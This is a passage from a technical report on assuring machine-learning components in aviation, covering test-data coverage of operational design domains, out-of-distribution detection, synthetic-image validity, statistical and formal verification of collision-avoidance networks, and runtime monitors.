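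Both conditions are necessary, because a function that always returned 1 would meet the first perfectly but be useless. The proposal does not prescribe a method. D needs no labelled images, which is a practical advantage when developers would otherwise have to mark four runway corners in every photograph.

Detecting that a whole test set differs from the intended distribution is easier than detecting that a single image does. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runway images as unusual. In a test set of 10,000 independent images, it should flag about 100, give or take 20. If it flags 200, the set almost certainly differs from the intended distribution, even though an engineer could not say which of the flagged images are unusual.

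The second condition is much harder to demonstrate because "out of distribution" includes everything else. A discriminator may reject photographs of cats and city streets but accept a runway with an unusual pattern of glare. An applicant therefore needs difficult examples that lie just outside the ODD, such as landings at dusk or in slightly too much haze. Good results on those examples still do not show that D would reject a condition nobody thought of.

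For the landing aid, EASA describes first reviewing the listed parameters and then building D with ODIN, a method that uses the confidence of a trained classifier. ODIN softens the classifier's output probabilities, changes the image very slightly to raise the highest one, and compares that probability with a threshold. The probability tends to be higher for images from the distribution the classifier learned. ODIN is unlikely to detect that a feature is unusual if the classifier has learned to ignore that feature.

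Cima and colleagues explain what can be inferred from a test that reduces images to fewer numbers. Let X be the distribution of real images, D_set a data set, and π the reduction, for example from an image to its brightness. If D_set is a fair sample of X, then π(D_set) is a fair sample of π(X), so a mismatch in brightness is evidence that D_set is not a fair sample. A match is only weak evidence that it is, since photographs of car parks could have the same distribution of brightness as photographs of runways. The more of the image π preserves, the stronger the evidence from a match.

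### Coverage in a learned representation

A network can learn the reduction, so an engineer does not have to choose it. The first half of an autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the second half builds an approximate copy of the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The short list is the learned representation. The inner layers of a landing aid's own network also produce such lists.

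DataEval, a software toolkit for examining data sets, includes a completeness measure of this kind. The measure divides each dimension of the representation at its quantiles, so that each interval holds the same number of images. It then reports the share of the resulting boxes that are empty and the centre of each empty box. An engineer can use an autoencoder to turn that centre back into a picture and judge whether it shows a plausible missing scene or nonsense.

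The main advantage of such a measure is that it can reveal variation nobody listed. If the data contain runways beside water and runways in haze, but no runway with both, and the representation separates those features, the missing combination appears as an empty box. A grid without a parameter for background could not reveal this gap.

The measure has its own limits. With ten dimensions and four intervals in each, there are 1,048,576 boxes, so a set of 10,000 images leaves at least 99% of them empty. Using two dimensions reduces this to 16 boxes but discards most of the information. The divisions also come from the data, so if the set has no snow, the boxes divide up only snow-free images and the score may still be excellent. Retraining the autoencoder changes the axes and therefore the score, even if the data are the same. An applicant could therefore hardly agree a required percentage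 with EASA in advance, although it could for cells over altitude and distance.

There is also little evidence here that a high coverage score means fewer failures. Although sign-sign coverage is a different kind of measure, the earlier experiment with it showed that coverage inside a network can rise while the test set becomes less demanding.

Engineers also disagree about how far to trust a learned representation in flight. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system whose developers used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images but did not treat it as a trusted component or rely on it for safety. Cima and colleagues consider such detection essential and want both the detector and the main network to have a high assurance level. Not relying on the detector for safety is easier to defend until an applicant has shown that unfamiliar images cause larger errors in its own system.

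An applicant can check whether distance in the representation predicts errors by ranking the validation images by their distance from the nearest training image, then comparing the error rate for the most isolated images with the rate for the rest. If the network gets the corner positions wrong in 8% of the most isolated tenth of images and 2% of the rest, the representation is useful for choosing further tests. If both figures are 2%, the representation's empty boxes are a poor guide to where the network fails.

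### Are synthetic runway images valid evidence?

Real landing images are expensive to collect. *Formal and Practical Elements* derives a failure probability of one in 10,000 per approach for its runway detector. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, but Balduzzi and colleagues describe flight tests with eighteen approaches. Filming more frames of each approach barely helps because those frames are not independent, just like extra rows from one simulated flight.

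*Formal and Practical Elements* therefore adds images from a physics-based rendering engine but uses only real images in its test set, which is a stricter rule than EASA's. An applicant who wants synthetic images to count towards test coverage has to show that the network responds to them as it would to photographs. Several methods can measure the difference, but they measure different aspects of it.

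The simplest method is to compare the brightness, contrast and entropy of the two sets of images. Any difference is easy to explain and often easy to correct, but these metrics are so crude that a match is only weak evidence that the sets are similar.

A common measure for artificial images in general is the Fréchet distance, which compares the two sets in a network's learned representation:

d² = |μ_r − μ_s|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_rΣ_s)^½)

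Here μ_r and μ_s are the average representations of the real and synthetic images, Σ_r and Σ_s are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The distance can therefore miss differences in the shape of the two distributions. For example, it is zero if the feature is −1 in half the real images and +1 in the other half, but follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the synthetic ones.

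Engineers can also train a classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones. If its accuracy on new images is near 50%, this classifier has learned no usable difference. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be using a trace of sensor noise that has no effect on finding a runway.

The most relevant way to compare real and synthetic images is to test the landing aid itself on both. Engineers take photographs from real approaches, render the same runway from the same positions in similar light, and run the network on each pair. They need to compare the results pair by pair because the overall failure rates can match even when the network fails on different images. For example, the network might fail on five of 100 real images and five of the 100 synthetic copies, but on both images in only one pair. Testing on the synthetic images would then have revealed only one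 of the five real failures. This method requires real photographs, so it cannot directly validate synthetic images of conditions that nobody has photographed.

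## Showing that the system behaves correctly inside a covered cell

A cell counts as covered once one test lands in it, even if the system gives dangerous advice in the rest of the cell. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a model can still behave incorrectly in a region that has been tested. To verify a cell, an applicant needs evidence about the untested encounters in it. The applicant can run many random tests and calculate how often the system could still fail, or try to prove mathematically that no encounter in the cell breaks a stated rule.

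### How a fault survives a test

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, give three conditions that must hold, in order, for a software fault to cause a failure. The test must execute the faulty code (execution), the code must produce a wrong internal value (infection), and that value must reach the output (propagation). Voas's model is called PIE, after the initials in reverse order.

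The small network introduced at the start has a weight of 4 that should be −4. The network uses this weight for every input, but its effect varies from input to input.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | What the wrong weight does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Multiplies zero, so the sum is right | No infection |
| (0.1, −1) | Gives a sum of −0.6 instead of −1.4, but the neuron passes on zero in both cases | Infection without propagation |
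| (0.1, 0) | Makes the neuron pass on 0.4 instead of zero | The error reaches the next layer |

Stefani and colleagues say that covering a cell meets only the execution condition. It may not meet even that, because if the network gives bad advice in one corner of a cell, a test in the opposite corner never reaches the problem.

Propagation is a particular concern for VerticalCAS. Each of its networks calculates nine scores, but only the best one determines the advisory, so a score can be badly wrong without changing the result. Voas and Miller warn that testing tends to miss faults in software with many possible inputs and few possible outputs, and they recommend exposing more of its internal values. Testers could record all nine scores and compare them with the lookup table that the networks imitate. Julian and Kochenderfer report that their networks chose the table's advisory 94.9% of the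 time, but comparing advisories alone cannot reveal score errors that were almost large enough to change the advisory.

PIE analysis estimates how well tests would expose faults. Engineers alter a line of code and count how often an internal value changes, then corrupt internal values and count how often the output changes. If three corruptions in ten affect the output, the estimated chance of propagation is 0.3. Stefani and colleagues suggest adding this kind of analysis to their coverage criterion. For a neural network, testers could alter individual weights and check whether the tests in a cell detect the change. This would only roughly imitate real defects, which probably involve many weights at once.

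Testers also have to recognise wrong outputs. *Ripples of a Mutation*, a study of planted faults, found that wrong internal values often propagated but did not always make a test fail. Checking those values would have exposed a significant share of the faults that the tests missed.

### How many tests a cell needs

Suppose the system fails with probability θ when a tester picks an encounter at random from a cell. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Voas and Miller quote a formula by Richard Hamlet that turns this into a confidence C that the failure probability is no higher than θ:

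C = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

Setting C to 0.95 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than about ten.

| Tests in the cell, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.095 |
| 300 | 0.010 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

A single passed test is therefore weak evidence that the system behaves correctly throughout a cell. Bounding the failure probability at one in a thousand in each of the 76,416 required cells takes about 229 million runs, or less than three days at 1,000 simulations a second. At the same rate, the 1.4 million cells that remain after restoring the previous advisory and the diverging encounters would take 48 days, and a grid of 50 million cells would take nearly five years.

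These bounds hold at 95% confidence for each cell separately. If every cell had a failure probability just above one in a thousand, about 3,800 of the 76,416 would still pass all their tests. For 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, testers need about 14,200 tests per cell, or 1.1 billion in total.

If the system passes one random test in each of the 76,416 cells, its average failure probability across the cells is below about 0.004%, with 95% confidence. But if it fails half the time in four of those cells, it still has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four tests.

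All of these figures depend on how the testers sample:

- The tests must come from separate encounters.
- The testers must draw encounters from the distribution that the bound describes. Uniform sampling bounds the share of the cell's volume where the system fails, but real encounters may cluster in the bad part.
- The draw must include conditions outside the five inputs. If every simulated pilot reacts at once, the bound says nothing about slow pilots.
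- The model must stay the same. Retraining it resets the count to zero.

Even if the failure rate is bounded at one in a thousand, the system could still fail throughout a region one-tenth as wide as the cell in each dimension, which is 3 feet of altitude, 20 feet a minute of vertical rate and a tenth of a second.

Voas and Miller hoped to rule out such small regions with PIE. If every possible fault would affect at least 1% of inputs, then 299 passed tests give 95% confidence that there are no faults. They called the technique experimental and had not shown that industrial programs could meet its conditions. An applicant would probably struggle to justify a minimum fault size for a neural network, because training can leave a bad region of any size.

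### Proving a rule for a whole cell

A formal verifier works with ranges instead of single points. In the small network, suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1. The first layer then outputs *a* between 0 and 0.5, *b* equal to 0, and *c* between 0 and 0.1. The first neuron of the second layer calculates 2*a* − 7*b* + *c*, so its value cannot exceed 1.1.

The true maximum is 1.0, because *a* is largest when x₁ is 0.1 and *c* is largest when x₁ is zero. If the rule is that the neuron must never exceed 1.05, the first calculation fails to prove it. The verifier can then split the region at x₁ = 0.05. The limits for the two halves are 0.7 and 1.05, which proves the rule for every point in the region.

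Modern verifiers calculate tighter limits, but many still split and recalculate in this way. Each run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

A standard set of problems comes from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs and gives a score to each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) lists the ten rules that researchers check. Under the second rule, if the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score. A verifier can check it as follows:

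1. Define the region. The intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 9 nautical miles), one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet a second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet a second or less. The two angles that describe the encounter can take any value.
2. Reverse the rule, and look for an encounter in which "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as each of the other four advisories.
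3. Calculate limits on the differences between the scores. If some other advisory must score higher throughout the region, no counterexample exists there.
4. Otherwise, split the region and repeat.

Where to split considerably affects the number of branches and the running time. In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, one method generated 17,619 branches on this rule, while another generated 6,927 and took 56% as long.

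The system chooses the option with the lowest score, so this rule only requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst-rated option. Proving the rule would not show that the aircraft avoid each other. Julian and Kochenderfer describe such rules as sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time.

### Rules that concern collisions

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* bases its rules on "safeable" regions, in which an advisory still leaves a way to avoid a collision. A network breaks a rule if it gives an advisory outside that advisory's safeable region when a safe alternative exists. This is a much better rule for a VerticalCAS cell, because a counterexample is a situation in which the network gives dangerous advice.

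In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer analysed whole encounters. Their nine VerticalCAS networks each have three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 neurons and nine outputs. They used a verifier called Reluval to determine which advisories each network could give anywhere in each of 653,600 cells. The analysis took about 52.5 million queries and 5.54 hours of processor time, or less than half a millisecond per query.

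The team then assumed that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell could occur anywhere in it, and calculated every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. It started with all cells at 40 seconds and repeated the calculation as time ran down, adding intruders that might arrive from above or below. When time reached zero, the smallest possible vertical separation was 390 feet, well over the 100-foot limit for a near collision. After another 29 seconds the set of reachable cells stopped changing, so the proof also covers all later times.

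This proof assumes that intruders fly level, that pilots respond immediately, and that pilots' accelerations stay within set limits. The proof still held when the team relaxed those limits by 5 feet per second squared, with a smallest separation of 101 feet, but it failed at 6. The limits relaxed by 5 include every acceleration assumed in the design of VerticalCAS except some that a pilot might choose when no advisory is active. The system may still be safe at 6, because the method includes some movements that cannot happen.

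Teuber and colleagues, who found unsafe advice from six VerticalCAS networks, checked for safety over the whole controllable state space and for unlimited time. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 proof considered only states that an encounter could reach from their starting conditions, which may explain the different result. This matters for coverage because testers who fill every cell will start some encounters in states outside that proof. Teuber and colleagues' method also lists every region that contains counterexamples instead of stopping at the first, which took 47 to 300 seconds in one set of experiments, depending on the network and the approximation used.

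Requiring proof that no collision can ever occur can be too strict when pilots are unpredictable. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* instead combines verified network behaviour with probabilities for the pilot's response, including a 20% chance of acceleration in the wrong direction, to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision. This limit is only as reliable as those probabilities, but it can cover pilot behaviour that the stricter proof has to exclude.

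### Limits of scale

The horizontal counterpart of VerticalCAS needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, although its networks also have only three inputs. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5%, Reluval took about a hundred times as long, and they could not prove safety.

In 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* described formal verifiers as too slow for real aerospace models and limited to small ReLU networks. The second limit has largely disappeared. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, supports many kinds of network, including transformers, and activation functions other than ReLU.

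Verifying networks that process images is still slow. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 60,000 tasks and a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It failed to finish 2,994 tasks (5%) overall and 14% of those for the worst network. The images measured 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, while an image from Daedalean's landing aid contains 256 times as many numbers as a 32 by 32 image. Each task also covered only tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph, so proving all 60,000 would not show what happens on a photograph that looks different.

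One way around this is to connect the network to a second network that generates its images. The competition includes such a system for an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check a cell of positions and headings much as it would check a VerticalCAS cell. The proof covers only the images the generator produces, so the applicant still has to show that they resemble what the camera sees.

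Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while an onboard processor rounds every result. The 2026 competition separately labelled counterexamples that depended on an output tolerance of 0.0001. It also included some problems only to catch errors in the verifiers, and it deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one. Under objective IMP-06, EASA expects applicants to confirm that converting the model for the aircraft's hardware has not damaged its properties, and anticipates that this will require specific techniques such as formal methods.

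### Stability tests and ForMuLA's proofs

EASA wants applicants to analyse the stability of both the training process (LM-11) and the finished model (LM-12). For LM-11, developers can replace some training data, add noise or start training from different random weights, then check how much the resulting model changes. For LM-12, a test campaign might try 1,000 random altitude errors of up to 25 feet in each test encounter. A verifier can cover every error up to 25 feet, including one that causes a failure but that the random tests missed.

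According to Cofer (2023), ForMuLA verified the stability, robustness and monotonicity of its bearing network. Monotonicity here means that the estimate of remaining life should move in the expected direction as the signs of wear increase. EASA describes the results as concrete evidence that such methods can support verification, but says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

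Most of these checks are local. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) replaces each rule for the whole domain with a set of rules around individual test points. It combines calculated limits on the outputs with simulations that search for counterexamples. The proofs cover a neighbourhood around each test point but not the space between neighbourhoods, and the paper leaves the size of the resulting error to future work. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) also combine testing with formal methods to check local stability in networks for aircraft maintenance.

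Collins also gave the annual competition three networks that estimate remaining life. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes their robustness and monotonicity rules as local. The robustness rules let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. A third kind of rule requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs stay within given ranges. This third kind suits cells best because its input ranges can match the cell's.

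EASA's 2024 concept paper calls formal methods promising for robustness but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". This was too pessimistic for VerticalCAS, since Julian and Kochenderfer had checked the networks across their whole grid five years earlier. When there are few inputs, local proofs can together cover a whole cell. Dividing each side of a three-dimensional cell into ten gives 1,000 small boxes, and a verifier can check them all. With ten inputs, the same division gives 10 billion boxes per cell.

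Later work has extended whole-domain checks to other small systems. The 2026 competition includes nine control tasks, with two to six state variables, in which a safety rule must hold everywhere in a bounded space. It has no comparable task for photographs, so EASA's description still fits the landing aid.

### Generalisation bounds

The best-known bounds on the gap between measured and operational error, which LM-04 asks for, depend on the complexity of the model. EASA gives this one, in which |D| is the number of training examples and δ is again the chance that the bound fails:

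gap < √{[d × ln(2|D| / d) + ln(1/δ)] / |D|}

The VC dimension, *d*, measures how complex a family of models is. Roughly, it is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Each of Julian and Kochenderfer's networks has 2,934 parameters, and the VC dimension of a ReLU network can be larger than its number of parameters. If *d* is 10,000, a million training examples limit the gap between measured error and error in operation to 0.23, at 95% confidence. A measured error of 1% could then mean an error of 24% in operation. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. For a larger network with a *d* of one million, a million examples give a limit of 0.83, which is practically useless.

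These bounds are loose because they must hold for every model in the family, including ones that merely memorise the data. Bounds from the test set, EASA's alternative, do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at 0.01 with 95% confidence, given about 18,400 independent encounters that had no influence on the model.

A statistical bound of this kind limits the average error over all encounters. A network with an average error below 1% could still fail everywhere in a cell that accounts for one encounter in a million.

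Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace has presented a formal alternative for networks that approximate a known function over a small, bounded set of inputs. The method repeatedly divides the input space and uses a verifier to bound the error, so the result needs no confidence level. VerticalCAS looks like a good candidate because its networks approximate a lookup table. The method could bound the difference between the network's scores and the table's in each cell, and divide any cell where the bound was too loose. For networks of this size, formal bounds could overcome the looseness that EASA described in 2024. The landing aid has far too many inputs to divide this way, and no table gives the correct answer for every possible photograph.

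## Closing gaps and assessing a coverage claim

The DLR team counted 74,415 required VerticalCAS cells without a test. The counting script also lists these cells. Stefani and colleagues propose converting each listed cell back into physical values, simulating the encounter and repeating the count until the list is empty. They give no figures for a second pass.

A cell may be empty because nobody has tested the condition, or because the condition is rare, dangerous to create or impossible. An applicant should find out which before choosing a response, because not every empty cell needs a simulation.

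### Five responses to an empty cell

| Response | Defensible when | Not defensible when |
|---|---|---|
| Run new scenarios | The simulator reproduces everything in the cell that affects the result | The gap concerns something the simulator leaves out, such as slow pilots |
| Collect real data | Aircraft can reach the condition safely, or a test team can stage it | The condition is a near collision |
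| Add synthetic data | Real data are impractical to collect, and the model responds to synthetic data as it does to real data | The synthetic data merely look realistic |
| Exclude the cell | A proof shows that the combination cannot occur or cannot cause harm | The only reason is that recorded traffic contains no example |
| Narrow the ODD | The aircraft can detect that it has left the ODD and can manage without the model | Pilots would still need the model there |

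For VerticalCAS, new scenarios and synthetic data are nearly the same, because a simulator can supply the same five numbers the network would receive in flight. The difference matters more for a landing aid, because testing it on rendered images requires separate evidence that they can stand in for photographs.

Excluding a cell and narrowing the ODD both shorten the list without a new test. An excluded cell stays inside the ODD, so if the proof is wrong, as with the DLR team's diverging encounters, the system gives untested advice there. If the applicant narrows the ODD, the aircraft must stop relying on the model outside the new limits. An applicant could remove haze from a landing aid's ODD if the pilot can land without the aid, but could hardly remove encounters with little time left from VerticalCAS's ODD, because that is when pilots most need advice.

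### Turning a missing cell into an encounter

The list of empty cells might include one in which a level intruder is 480 to 510 feet above, one's own aircraft is climbing at 1,400 to 1,600 feet a minute, and 19 to 20 seconds remain. A tester picks a random point in the cell, such as 500 feet, 1,500 feet a minute and 19.5 seconds.

The simulator also needs values that the cell does not contain. The tester could put one's own aircraft at 20,000 feet and the intruder at 20,500, flying toward each other at 400 knots each. They close at about 1,350 feet a second, so the intruder starts about 4.3 nautical miles ahead. If nobody acts, one's own aircraft climbs 487.5 feet before they meet and passes 12.5 feet below the intruder.

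The tester repeats the encounter for each of the nine previous advisories, which covers all nine networks. The pilot's reaction time also matters. If the network advises "do not climb" and the pilot levels off at a quarter of g, levelling off takes about 3 seconds and another 39 feet of climb.

| Pilot's delay | Total climb | Vertical separation when the aircraft pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 ft | 461 ft |
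| 5 s | 164 ft | 336 ft |
| 15 s | 414 ft | 86 ft, a near collision |

An advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more would let the current climb continue, which would lead to the 12.5-foot miss. The tester should set the pass rule before the run, for example at least 100 feet of separation after any delay of up to 5 seconds.

The aircraft could reach this cell even with a working system, because the intruder may have levelled off only a moment ago, after a climb or descent that posed no threat. VerticalCAS would then have had no reason to intervene earlier and would first have to handle the encounter with 19.5 seconds left.

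Testing each of the 74,415 empty cells with nine previous advisories and two reaction times takes about 1.34 million runs, or 22 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. Each run also passes through other cells as time counts down, so the tester should recount the empty cells after each batch.

*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a DLR framework, still in development, that would automate much of this work. It is meant to use one model of the ODD to generate scenarios inside the domain and at its edges, evaluate their coverage, and build a monitor for use in flight. Its simulator can show the effects of rain, snow, fog and daylight. Because the tests and the monitor come from the same model, they share the same limits, but anything the model omits will be missing from both.

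### How closing gaps can spoil the test data

Adding a test to an empty cell does no harm by itself, but using the test set to guide changes to the model is risky. If the network gives bad advice in the 500-foot encounter, for example, the developers might add 200 similar encounters to the training data, retrain the network and run the same test again. A pass would then show that the network has learned this encounter, but it would be much weaker evidence about the rest of the cell.

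Developers can also spoil a test set by using it to choose the best of many versions of a network. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which fails in 1% of encounters, and run them all on the same 1,000 tests. If the versions fail on different encounters, the best one will typically fail about five tests instead of ten, so its measured failure rate will be about half its true rate. The coverage ratio can't reveal this bias or copying from the test set, because it depends only on where the tests lie.

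EASA's *Concept Paper* says only that such rework after poor test results "may invalidate the test data set". An applicant might therefore argue that the old set is still usable after retraining to fill a gap, since developers learn less from an empty cell than from a failed test. Replacing the set is safer in both cases, because developers who know which conditions the tests cover can favour those conditions without meaning to.

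The applicant can keep the sets apart as follows:

1. Fix the cells and the number of tests per cell before generating any data.
2. Have a separate team prepare several sealed test sets, with no encounters in common.
3. Count the coverage of each sealed set and fill its gaps before running the model on it. The count needs only the inputs, so it reveals nothing about the model's performance.
4. Let developers look for gaps and failures in the validation data, and retrain as often as they like.
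5. Freeze the model and run it once on one sealed set.
6. If the results lead to any change in the model, move that set to the development data and open another.

A new sealed set is easy to produce for VerticalCAS, because a program can pick a new random point in every cell, but producing one for a landing aid could require another season of flights over new runways.

Even if every attempt uses a new test set, a model that should fail can still pass by luck. If its chance of passing is 5% per attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The applicant should therefore report every attempt.

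### Detecting in flight that the aircraft has left the ODD

An aircraft can leave the ODD however well the tests cover it. A runtime monitor compares current conditions with the ODD's limits. If conditions cross a limit, the monitor warns the pilot or switches to another source of advice. EASA's objective EXP-05 calls for this ability and applies it to both the range and the distribution of the inputs.

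In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched the drone's camera images for people on the landing pad. One part of the monitor checked the drone's position and the flight conditions listed below.

| Parameter | OD | ODD |
|---|---|---|
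| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

Another part checked each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and share of sharp edges. A safety switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if the conditions passed both parts' checks.

In October 2022 the team made twelve flights, using mannequins in place of people. Six went outside the limits for altitude, speed or camera angle. From 6,993 images, the team picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand. Across all 587, the network found 51% of the labelled objects (its recall), and 74% of its detections were correct (its precision). For the images inside the three limits, recall rose to 87% and precision to 96%.

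The size of this improvement depends partly on the flight plan. A person looks tiny from 80 metres, so flying at that height probably lowered the overall score. The result still supports the chosen limits, because the network worked much better inside them.

On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so a simple threshold would separate the two sets of images. The test covered only one kind of blur, but it shows why a monitor should check several image properties.

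The team also compares each image with the training images as a whole, using the Mahalanobis distance *d*:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x holds the image's properties, μ holds their averages in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose two properties have a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 1.5. An image 1.5 above in one and 1.5 below in the other has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual alone. A lower cut-off rejects more images, which should make the remaining detections more reliable but leaves the pilot without a detection more often.

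### What the monitor cannot detect

Even inside the three limits, the network missed 13% of the labelled objects. An ODD monitor cannot detect these misses, because the conditions are acceptable and only the network's output is wrong. Misses are also more dangerous than false detections, because missing a person could let a landing continue, while a false detection delays it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* draws the same distinction between ODD monitoring and traditional safety monitoring, which focuses on safety conditions.

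The altitude limits leave another gap. The ODD's lower limit is 20 metres, so the monitor would correctly reject detections during the last 20 metres of a landing, when someone could still walk onto the pad.

A monitor also depends on its sensors. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues converted written ODDs into monitoring rules and ran them on logs from drone flights and a flight simulator. They point out that if a parameter cannot be measured, or its sensor fails, nobody can establish whether the aircraft is inside the ODD.

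The conversion can also introduce errors. The drone's ODD gives height above the ground, but its log records altitude above sea level. In the team's example, the limits of 20 and 50 metres become 200 and 230 metres, which implies a ground elevation of 180 metres. If someone entered the ground elevation as 210 metres, the monitor would accept heights of 50 to 80 metres and reject nearly all of the correct range.

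The monitor in the flight tests is not yet linked to the autopilot, so the tests do not show that an aircraft can recover safely after a warning. Torens and colleagues also leave open whether the network may resume once conditions return to normal. If not, a single gust that tilts the camera could disable the network for the rest of the flight.

A monitor that caught every failure of a learned function, inside or outside the ODD, would solve more of these problems. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) questions whether such a monitor is feasible, but presents the idea as more promising for functions whose logic engineers can specify precisely. VerticalCAS fits that description better than a person detector does, because engineers can calculate whether an advisory leaves the aircraft a safe way to avoid a collision.

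### Coverage within a wider safety argument

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is a report on combining different kinds of evidence. It builds a safety argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the report and published it in July 2026, but it comes mainly from GE Aerospace researchers and is not FAA policy.

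Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own input filter and neural network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. For research purposes, the team assigned the system level A, two levels above the highest that EASA currently accepts for a learned function.

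The argument has three main claims, called Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what the people who need the system want it to do.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Each claim depends on premises that need their own evidence. A coverage ratio could support the premises about data but could not establish any of the three claims alone.

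The "foreseeable operating conditions" play much the same role as EASA's OD and ODD, and include all known normal and abnormal conditions. Paul and colleagues ask who should specify them and in how much detail, and want customers, safety engineers, AI engineers, regulators and others to agree on the answer. They leave open how to define an abnormal input when designing the filter, and how to test efficiently whether data represent complex conditions.

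| Issue | EASA | Paul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Test data should reach the whole ODD; counting points in hypercubes is one suggested method | Data should relate statistically to the operating conditions; no prescribed method |
| Separation of data | A test set independent of the training and validation sets | Qualification data independent of all development data |
| Remaining errors | Extra protection where learning assurance leaves too much risk | Requirements on the model or on the equipment that receives its output |

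EASA gives more guidance on coverage itself, but the FAA-sponsored report is more useful for connecting a weakness in the model to its effect on the aircraft, as its data illustrate. The team used a public set of simulated images from one runway, with about 45,000 training images and 6,600 test images for each of four conditions: morning, afternoon, overcast and night. If those conditions were the only parameter, coverage would be 100%. Yet the network trained on all four had an error score of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. The images came from a camera on the right wing, so they omit the views from the other two cameras.

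Under one of the team's requirements, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This protects against independent errors. If each network were wrong 1% of the time, independently, all three would be wrong together about once in a million cycles. But networks trained on the same data could all make the same mistake at night, and their matching estimates would not trigger the announcement.

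The input filters also create a risk, because a network produces no estimate when its filter rejects an image. If all three filters reject their input during landing, the aircraft loses its steering data, which the team classes as a catastrophic failure. Switching off a model outside its ODD is therefore safe only if something else can take over.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can ask these questions about any coverage figure.

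| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| Which parameters does it count? | The list contains the model's inputs and nothing about sensors, pilots or equipment faults |
| Who set the bins, and when? | The developers chose the widths alone, or changed them after the first count |
| What did the applicant exclude, and on what proof? | The reason is "unlikely" or "not in our data", or the proof assumes something the ODD does not, such as a level intruder |
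| Which data fill the cells? | The applicant counts rows instead of separate encounters, or cannot say how often the model changed after a test set was opened |
| What did the applicant verify in each cell? | There is a list of filled cells but no pass rule or list of failures, or one average result stands for the whole ODD |

The assessor should also ask for the coverage figure with the excluded cells counted. A VerticalCAS test set with one test in each of the 76,416 required cells covers 100% of them, but about 40% of the 192,000 cells that existed before the DLR team applied its constraints, and 0.14% of the full grid of 55 million cells.

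To check the bins, the assessor can ask for a recount with every bin shifted by half its width. Even a good test set will score lower. For example, if each cell of a large three-parameter grid contains one randomly placed test, coverage falls from 100% to about 66%. An applicant who expects the figure to stay at 100% probably thinks it describes the whole domain, when it describes only one grid.

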